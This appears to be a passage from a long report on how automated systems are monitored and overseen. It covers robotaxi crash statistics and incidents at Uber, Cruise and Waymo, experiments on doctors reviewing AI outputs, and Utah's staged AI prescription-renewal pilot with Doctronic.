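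Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. 凤凰网科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a report by the website Electrek, put Tesla's total at 380,000 driverless miles in late July 2026. Even if Tesla's cars had no police-reportable crashes in those miles, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their crash rate at 7.9 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate in the IIHS study. Tesla would need about 740,000 miles without such a crash to lower the bound to the human rate.

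Because mileage data were missing, Jang compared the types of crashes that automated and human-driven cars had, rather than the number. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a turning car crosses another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human-driven ones. The method includes every company that reports to NHTSA, but it can't be used to distinguish safe companies from dangerous ones, because the shares would stay the same if a company's cars had ten times as many crashes of every type.

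### Tempe, 2018: the safety driver looked away

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 had a safety driver to check its driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't issue regulations, found that the driver had looked at her phone repeatedly during the trip and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

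Uber had made the driver's job harder. In late 2017 it cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, who had to watch the road and monitor the system alone. Cameras recorded the driver, but Uber seldom reviewed the recordings. Engineers had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, and had programmed Uber's software to wait a second before braking hard, to prevent false alarms. In both cases, Uber relied on the driver to react in time.

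Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state eight days after the crash. Uber stopped its tests elsewhere too and went back to two employees per car when it resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December. It sold the programme to the start-up Aurora two years later. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

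The NTSB asked NHTSA to make its voluntary safety assessments compulsory and to evaluate them, but NHTSA did neither. NHTSA's 2021 reporting order ensured that it would learn about crashes, but not about a safety driver who had been inattentive for months without anything going wrong. Uber could have found such inattention by checking its own recordings. Laboratory experiments on vigilance test how well people can watch a system that rarely fails.

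### San Francisco, 2023: the fallback did the harm

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

The car's software misidentified the collision as a side impact, so it started moving the car out of traffic to reach a minimal risk condition. That would usually be sensible, because a car stopped in a lane can cause another crash, but here the safest action was to stay still. A test that checked only whether the car could pull over after a collision would have counted this as a success.

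Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and changed it so that they would remain stationary after similar collisions. The company estimated that without the fix, a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one per 10 million miles, a 50,000-mile test would have had only about a 0.5% chance of encountering one. A safety case could have revealed the problem much earlier if someone had asked how the car would detect a person underneath it.

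The day after the crash, Cruise staff, who had video of the whole event, met officials from the DMV and other agencies but didn't mention the dragging. The DMV said the video it saw ended at the car's first stop, while Cruise said it had played the complete recording. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and reported that connection problems may have interrupted the video. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

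The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it considered the cars unsafe and believed the company had misrepresented the facts. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It then admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid another $500,000. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

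Cruise's false report is a greater problem for monitoring than its software fault. Every crash study depends on companies' reports, and an omission can make a severe failure look like an ordinary collision caused by somebody else. Teoh and colleagues counted two possibly police-reportable Cruise crashes with pedestrians in driverless operation. If a company reported only that the car braked and stopped in one of these crashes, the count would still be correct, but the data would omit the most dangerous part of the car's behaviour.

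### School buses: an update that didn't solve the problem

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights until the lights go off. Waymo's cars often stopped correctly but set off too early. According to the company's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would proceed before it had switched off its lights or folded away its stop sign.

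The fault affected software that Waymo released on 20 August 2025, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, and the company changed the software again on 5 November. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after news reports that a Waymo car had driven around a bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. NHTSA thought there had probably been other cases because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

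The school district in Austin documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and Atlanta's schools recorded six more (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). In one of the Austin cases, a car moved off while a student was still crossing. Five of the violations happened after Waymo had told the district that an update would fix the problem (The Robot Report). The district asked the company to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo refused because it believed its updates were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

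Waymo filed a recall on 10 December covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo owns its fleet and can update every car remotely, whereas in an ordinary recall owners have to take their cars to a garage, and many never do. But installing an update on every car does not prove that it fixes the defect. NTSB investigators are examining two more incidents in Austin, on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete.

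No collisions had been reported when Waymo filed the recall, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The violations therefore had no effect on Waymo's crash rate. NHTSA learned of them because the buses had cameras, the districts kept count and journalists took an interest. Violations that nobody films, such as failing to give way to pedestrians on a quiet street, could continue for much longer.

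Even a fault that injured people could go unnoticed in an average injury rate. If the August update had caused one extra injury crash for every five million miles, it would have caused four or five in the 11 weeks before the November release, when the fleet drove about 22 million miles. Waymo's injury rate for those weeks would have risen from 0.67 to 0.87 per million miles, still far below its human benchmark of 3.77. Those four or five crashes would be part of a total of about 183 up to June 2026.

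Waymo combines all its software versions in its published results because splitting the miles by version would make each estimate less precise. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the overall benefit, but a regulator trying to catch a bad update also needs figures for each version. It also needs reports of particular kinds of mistakes, because the total number of crashes will usually change too little to reveal the problem.

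### A power cut and too many requests for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that they could go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But so many requests came in at once that the replies were late, and cars waiting in the road added to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening.

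The design works when requests are spread out. Suppose 40 assistants can each answer two requests a minute, or 80 in total. If 300 cars each ask for help after five minutes of driving, there are at most 60 requests a minute, and the assistants can keep up. In a power cut, each car might ask after every minute of driving. The assistants can still answer only 80 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer every 3.75 minutes on average and spends 2.75 of those minutes standing still.

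The company would not notice this problem in normal operations, because the average wait for help would be short. It would have to test what happens when most of the fleet needs help at once. Hiring enough assistants for the worst hour of the year would be expensive, so it may be better to make the cars less dependent on them. Waymo chose this approach, and said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out.

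California's Public Utilities Commission said it was looking into the incident. The DMV's new requirement to report stranded cars will make such failures easier to count, but the reports are monthly, and the failures need to be fixed sooner than that.

### From suspending a service to limiting it

Cruise's suspension shows that regulators can take a dangerous service off the road quickly, but stopping a whole fleet over a narrower problem could do more harm than good. Replacing Waymo's cars with human drivers would mean about six more injury crashes a week, assuming two million miles a week and the injury rates that Waymo publishes. The true figure would be lower, because nobody would replace the miles that the cars drive empty, and Waymo's benchmark may be too high. Still, a regulator that can only suspend the whole fleet has good reason to hesitate over a fault that affects school buses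 for two hours a day.

The DMV had already tried a milder approach in August 2023, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of the company's cars collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed. Under the April 2026 rules, the department can order such limits without a company's agreement.

Companies can also impose such limits themselves while they work on a repair. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its software because its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo did not yet have a permanent fix, but NHTSA recorded that by 20 April the company had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps. These limits keep most of the service running and keep the cars out of the conditions in which the fault is dangerous, as long as the company can tell in time which roads will flood.

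A limit on fleet size, by contrast, can reduce the harm from faults that nobody has found yet. Suppose a new fault injures someone once every five million miles, and the company needs six weeks after the first injury to find and fix it. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would cause another 2.4 injuries in that time, on average. A fleet a tenth of the size would cause 0.24. But the smaller fleet would take about 25 weeks to have its first injury, instead of two and a half, so a company that expands after a few months without one may not have driven far enough to reveal the fault. In October 2026, Claims Journal carried reports that Waymo planned to expand its fleet fivefold to 20,000 cars.

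A regulator has to know about a fault to choose the right limit. The notices that California police can now send to manufacturers should help, because they record traffic violations that don't end in a crash. In *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026), the engineer Phil Koopman argues that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large company, and that what happens after a violation matters more. For example, a cluster of notices about school buses could lead the DMV to keep a company's cars off certain streets when children are travelling.

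Local authorities in Texas have no power to regulate driverless cars, so the Austin school district could only ask the company for changes. In California, the DMV could now order similar changes. But its limits on place, speed or weather would not clearly have dealt with Cruise's dragging fault, which could have occurred on any street where the cars drove. When a company conceals how its car behaved, the regulator can't know which limit would be enough, so suspending the whole service may be the only safe choice until it has the facts.

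## Experiments on whether the human check helps

After the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber went back to putting two employees in each test car. Adding a human check makes a system safer only if the person catches the system's errors without adding more of their own. Most controlled tests of this involve doctors, and reviewers did worse in them than many rules on human oversight assume.

### The value of a reviewer

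Suppose a system errs at rate e. A reviewer catches a share c of those errors and wrongly overturns a share w of the correct outputs. Review reduces the total number of errors when

e × c > (1 − e) × w

The left side is the rate of errors removed and the right side is the rate of errors added. The formula assumes that rejecting a wrong output leads to the right one. This is true of yes-or-no decisions, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

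Take a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and overturns 2% of correct outputs.

| Per 1,000 decisions | System errs in 10% | System errs in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 60 | 12 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 18 | 20 |
| Errors after review | 58 | 28 |

This reviewer nearly halves the errors of the weaker system but increases those of the better one. Review reduces errors only when the system's own error rate is above w/(c + w), or 3.2%. A reviewer who works the same way throughout can therefore be useful when a system is new and harmful once it has improved.

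The two kinds of mistake are rarely equally harmful, so each side of the formula should be multiplied by the harm of its errors. In retinal screening at 10% prevalence, about 1.5% of the patients IDx-DR clears have the disease. Suppose a doctor rechecks the cleared patients and finds half of the missed cases, which may be optimistic, since ophthalmologists in the older studies found between 33% and 73% of all cases. The recheck would then reduce total errors only if the doctor needlessly referred fewer than about one in 130 of the healthy patients. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the limit is about one in 13.

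### People, AI and both together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The researchers expressed differences in standard deviations to combine tests with different scoring. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

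The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. People working with the AI did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better at the task, but 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One group of experiments used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it.

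Regulators usually consider letting an AI act without a human check when it performs about as well as people or better. In those cases, a human and an AI together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. But the results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers rather than professionals. Using the higher of the two measured scores as the baseline also exaggerates the difference slightly, because which score is higher depends partly on luck.

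Experiments with generative AI show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI to find and read the studies they analyzed, and checked small samples of its work themselves. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, people working with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse, on average, than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. They did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though the analysis can't establish that dividing the work caused the improvement.

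### Why radiologists gained nothing from a good AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, although it used only the X-ray.

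Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. Their assessments moved towards the predictions, which made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and less accurate when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought their assessments 4% closer to the reference standard.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same image. Suppose the odds of disease start even, and a shadow on the X-ray leads the radiologist to put them at 3 to 1. If the AI also arrives at 3 to 1 because of the same shadow, it adds no new information, and the probability of disease should stay at 75%. A radiologist who treated the two readings as independent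 and gave the AI full weight would multiply the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. The radiologists in the study gave it about a quarter of that weight, which would still raise the odds to about 4 to 1, or 80%.

Given these mistakes, the best policy was to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hadn't seen its prediction. If a missed diagnosis was harmful enough, radiologists would be involved in about half the cases. This supports the basic design of AutoPap and ChestLink, in which software closes the clearest cases and people read the rest. But AutoPap's readers knew how the machine had ranked each slide, which may have made their reading less useful as a separate check.

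The MASAI trial of breast screening doesn't contradict these results, because none of its groups had mammograms read by software alone.

### Doctors using language models

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose, with or without GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

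Some of the same researchers then tested a more structured procedure in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues). The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave its opinion second and 85% when it went first. The AI alone averaged 87%, so the procedure closed most of the gap, but the clinicians still did not improve on the AI.

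Physicians also leave out good advice from AI. A randomised study later added to *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) gave 101 physicians cases that family doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those without AI, but worse than leading models alone. Adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their plans would have produced higher scores than either their own plans or the recommendations they got from GPT-5.4. The physicians and the AI made different mistakes, so a good reviewer could have improved on the AI's advice. But more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, which are hard to catch because a reviewer who checks each recommendation may never think of the missing one.

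The formula applies directly to an experiment in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, saw the answer and sources from an AI assistant called CORA, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, which looks like a success for human judgement with AI support.

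The published counts imply that CORA's answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions that CORA got wrong (c = 34%), but with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 that it got right (w = 10%). Treated as reviewers of CORA, they would have added a net 36 errors. At those rates, review would help only if CORA were wrong more than about 24% of the time. However, the physicians had no patient to examine and may have been reluctant to abandon an answer they had already given.

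CORA's sources were meant to make its answers easier to check. In cases where a physician had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

All these experiments scored answers to written cases or stored images, and better answers may not lead to measurably better health. In a Kenyan trial with more than 9,600 patients, independent clinicians rated treatment plans higher when the treating clinician had an AI assistant. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

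### Accepting wrong answers and losing skill

Automation bias can make c very low. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

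Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Those who received correct AI advice scored 85%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73%. Neither group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have scored higher without it.

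Both experiments contained far more errors than a good system would make. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the software was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists lost accuracy in 32 readings, and the researchers attributed only 12 of those losses to adopting the software's mistake. Professionals working with an accurate system can therefore avoid most of its errors, at least in a trial.

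Over time, reviewers may lose the skill they need to disagree with the software. A 2025 observational study in Poland found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and 22.4% after. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used such software, and found no significant loss of skill. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before and 27.2% after. But the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Any loss also matters for systems without a reviewer, because people still need the skill to handle the cases that the software refers to them.

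### How long people keep watching

The driver of a partly automated car has to supervise a system that rarely needs help. In one road test, drivers had to intervene only every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two to three and a half hours at 70 mph. Attention fades much sooner. In Norman Mackworth's 1940s experiments, people watching a dial for rare jumps of its hand missed more of them after about half an hour.

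Later research found similar declines in cars. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues gave drivers a detection task on real roads, and their performance declined faster with the automation on than in manual driving. Drivers can also become more distracted as they get used to the automation. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports on 29 drivers, in three groups, over four weeks. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or take both hands off the wheel when using Volvo's Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Two of the three groups were also more distracted with Pilot Assist than in the first two weeks.

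Drivers also need time to take over, and the Uber driver in Tempe had about one second. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. A car at 70 mph travels about 60 to 800 metres in that time.

People who search images tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory task that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Reviewers of a more reliable AI system have fewer errors to catch, and may therefore miss a larger share of them. They usually raise fewer false alarms too, so the net effect has to be measured.

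### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many laws nevertheless treat a human reviewer as a safeguard in itself. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default in American rules for government AI. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 40 such policies and argues that people can't do what the policies require. A policy can then make things worse by legitimising a flawed system. Instead of defending an unreliable algorithm, an agency can point to the official who signs off the algorithm's decisions, and the official gets the blame when one is wrong.

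Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. His argument therefore does not support removing the reviewer and keeping the algorithm. Removing a weak check on a bad algorithm makes the outcome slightly worse.

### What a reviewer can still add

The strongest reason to keep a human reviewer is that some cases are unlike any the system was tested on. A doctor may know that a patient has just had surgery, or notice signs of a disease the software can't detect. IDx-DR, for example, can't detect glaucoma. An experiment with few such cases will underestimate the reviewer's value.

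Reviewers can also reveal that a system has got worse. Suppose the reviewer in the table checks 5,000 outputs a month, and an update raises the error rate from 2% to 4%. The number of overturned outputs would rise from about 158 to 216, far more than chance would usually produce. If the reviewer checked only 10% of those outputs, the number would rise from about 16 to 22, which could easily be chance. But if the reviewer has stopped disagreeing with the system, the number of overturned outputs won't change much in either case.

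A named reviewer gives patients and courts somebody to question. But holding a person responsible for errors they had no realistic chance of catching is unfair. A company can also accept liability without a reviewer, as the maker of IDx-DR does. People affected by a decision may also want a person to hear their objections. Hearing objections requires a reviewer only for contested cases, but the reviewer must be willing to change the result, unlike banks that almost always follow a low SCHUFA score.

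Most of these benefits don't require a person to approve every output. A company can send uncertain cases to a person, sample enough outputs to detect a decline in quality, and offer a review to anyone who objects. Checking every output is hard to replace when the system is confidently wrong and only someone looking at that case would notice.

### Conditions for a useful review

Reviewers need enough time to reach their own view. In a trial of 92 physicians, GPT-4 improved scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. An employer that introduces AI to speed up the work may not allow the extra time.

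Human checkers also need information the system doesn't have, such as the clinical history in the radiology experiment. A second look at the same image helps less. Experts who read the handheld retinal camera's pictures also missed every severe case that the software had missed.

Having clinicians record their opinion before they see the AI's output helps to keep the two judgements separate, but the AI also has to produce its output without being given the clinician's opinion. In a sample of cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it was given them first, and in 3% when it wasn't. Much of the apparent agreement was probably the AI repeating the clinician's diagnoses.

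A reviewer must be able to refuse an output without being penalised for the delay. Employers can count how often reviewers overturn outputs to see whether they use this power, and have experts judge a sample of those decisions to estimate w.

An employer can measure c by inserting known errors among the real cases, much as airports add images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The planted errors also give reviewers something to find, which may help them stay alert. But they have to resemble the system's real mistakes, and the employer must remove any that reviewers miss before they affect anyone.

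The evidence for these conditions is still limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on oversight as conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, so reviewers in ordinary workplaces may behave differently.

### What regulators compared

Regulators mostly compared the system alone with a standard or with existing human practice. The FDA judged IDx-DR against a reading centre's grades, and no clinician in the trial reviewed the software's results. The AutoPap study came closer to testing human review because it compared two complete procedures, but it didn't measure how many of the machine's errors a reader would have caught. California requires test miles with and without a safety driver, but doesn't require companies to estimate how many crashes the driver prevented or caused.

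Even less evidence supports rules that keep a human reviewer. European law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions but doesn't require companies to measure whether the intervention corrects errors. The FDA's test for image-marking software is whether clinicians do better with it than without it. CORA would easily pass that test, even though the physicians made more errors than CORA did.

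The missing comparison doesn't necessarily require another trial. If a maker tests clinicians on images with known answers and the software gives its own answer for each image, the maker can also count how many of the software's errors the clinicians corrected and how many of its correct answers they rejected.

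## Withdrawing review by stages: Utah's prescription renewal pilot

In Utah's pilot for AI prescription renewals, physicians must at first approve every renewal the software recommends before it goes to the pharmacy. In the next phase they check renewals after the pharmacy has received them, and eventually they check only a sample. California's permits for driverless cars also withdraw supervision in stages. But Utah's physicians record when they disagree with the software, so the state can learn what difference their review makes before reducing it.

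The software belongs to Doctronic, a startup that offers a free AI health assistant and paid video visits with physicians. In October 2025, the company signed an agreement with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's health professionals. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

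### What Utah waived

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's signed *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* allows Doctronic's AI to authorise renewals of Utah residents' verified prescriptions. The licensing division agrees not to treat this as practising without a licence. It also agrees not to discipline clinicians just for being the named prescriber on such a renewal, provided they have no direct contact with the patient. Once prior review ends, the named prescriber can therefore be a physician who has never read the case.

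Federal law and the state's privacy rules still apply, and an injured patient can still sue. Doctronic must send the Office monthly figures on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, and how often physicians agreed. It must also report complaints and any adverse health outcome it learns of. Either the Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but the licensing division cannot do so on its own.

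The agreement was for 12 months and could be extended once, by up to a year. The Utah Office of AI Policy lists its objectives as observing and learning, protecting the public, and fostering innovation. The last two can conflict when a company wants to move to a phase with less review.

### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Suppose a woman has no refills left for amlodipine, a common blood pressure drug. Doctronic first has to tell her on its website that she is dealing with AI, how the company will use her data and how to complain to the state. She creates an account and proves her identity through an outside service. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches hers. It then searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a newer prescription. If her doctor has since changed the dose, the case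 goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

The AI then asks her how she takes the drug and why, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, recent illnesses, laboratory tests, and any other medicines and supplements. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it sends her pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. In the first phase, a physician must approve the renewal before it is sent. The charge is $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

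The AI must escalate complicated or risky cases to a physician, and patients can ask for one at any point. But if the software can't read the label or match the name, it gives the patient an email address for technical support. This is a poor fallback for someone with two tablets left, and weaker than IDx-DR's referral to a specialist.

The AI may only renew prescriptions written by a licensed clinician. It can't change the dose or renew controlled substances, such as opioids. The agreement lists the permitted drugs, which include antidepressants and birth control pills. There are 191 of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

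### Three phases without pass marks

In phase one, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. In phase three, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. This phase also includes a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

Later review can still prevent much of the harm from a wrong renewal. If a physician finds a mistake the next morning, the patient may have taken only one tablet from a 90-day supply, and a phone call can stop her from taking more. But the review has to happen quickly, and the agreement sets no deadline for reviews in phase two.

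Published accounts of the phases differ. Dinsmore describes prior review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by a random sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare also reports a 10% sample, but in phase two. Both accounts differ greatly from the signed text, though the terms may have changed, because the Office's director can amend the plan in writing. The drug list has at least nine classes, so Dinsmore's version would require at least 2,250 prior reviews. Under Fierce Healthcare's version, physicians would never look at most of the phase-two decisions they were supposed to check.

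The agreement also lists benchmarks but sets no passing score for any of them. They include the share of requests the AI approves, how often its decisions match physicians', and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human. Phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed, but no benchmark in any phase measures how many patients are harmed.

Utah did set pass marks in a later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Legion could pass the first stage with four disagreements, a result compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%. Even so, a company held to a fixed pass mark can't argue afterwards that a lower agreement rate was satisfactory. The state may have had little idea in 2025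 what agreement rate to expect from Doctronic, but it could have set a pass mark after the first few months, before deciding on phase two.

### The evidence before the pilot

Doctronic's proposal relied on a study that compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The company's two founders helped write the study. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. In roughly 90 cases, the AI and the clinician disagreed about what was wrong but still proposed compatible treatments. This is plausible in urgent care because different minor infections may call for the same rest and fluids, which also makes agreement on treatment an easy test to pass.

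The study also tested the wrong task, because urgent-care patients usually have a new complaint. In a renewal, the patient already has a diagnosis and a treatment, and the clinician has to notice whether anything has changed that makes the drug unsafe or useless. Doctronic could have tested this without putting anyone at risk by using past renewal requests, including some from patients whose kidney function had worsened or who had been prescribed an interacting drug by a second doctor. Before the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it had results from a trial of the product doing its actual task in ordinary clinics.

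### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The table converts its percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first physician agreed | 655 |
| – first physician wanted more information, second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| – neither physician found renewal appropriate on the information collected | 22 |
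| AI escalated the case | 280 |
| – physician considered the escalation appropriate | 193 |
| – physician considered it overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. The 91% is the better figure because, as in the EyeArt study, the second review covered only the disagreements, so it could only improve the software's result. If second physicians had also read the other 655 cases and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have agreed with the AI in 86% of recommended renewals.

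Neither figure would meet Legion's pass mark. The comparison is a little unfair, since Doctronic covers many more kinds of drugs, and a request for a recent laboratory result isn't a finding that the renewal was dangerous. But it does show how much passing depends on what the state counts as agreement.

The physicians thought 31% of the escalations were unnecessary. The state called this caution "appropriate and welcome" for a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. An unnecessary escalation delays the patient and makes the company pay a physician's fee. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This could help patients but might also let through some of the 193 cases that needed a physician. Results from the first five months can't show how many, because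 the software didn't approve those cases. The agreement has no rule on when such a change would require a new round of prior review.

### Why agreement is not a measure of harm

The physicians who reviewed these cases work for Doctronic, and a high agreement rate brings the company closer to selling renewals without paying a physician to read each one. The reviewers may be conscientious, but the state can't tell that from how often they agree with the AI. They also know what the AI has recommended, which makes automation bias more likely. A stronger test would have outside physicians decide a random selection of the same cases without seeing the AI's recommendation.

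Even independent reviewers could miss errors that come from the interview. Suppose a patient taking apixaban, which prevents blood clots, has started taking ibuprofen for a bad knee. The combination makes bleeding more likely. If she doesn't think of ibuprofen as a medicine and leaves it out, the AI recommends renewal, and the physician agrees because the record doesn't mention ibuprofen. The case counts as a success for both the AI and the physician even though the patient may end up in hospital.

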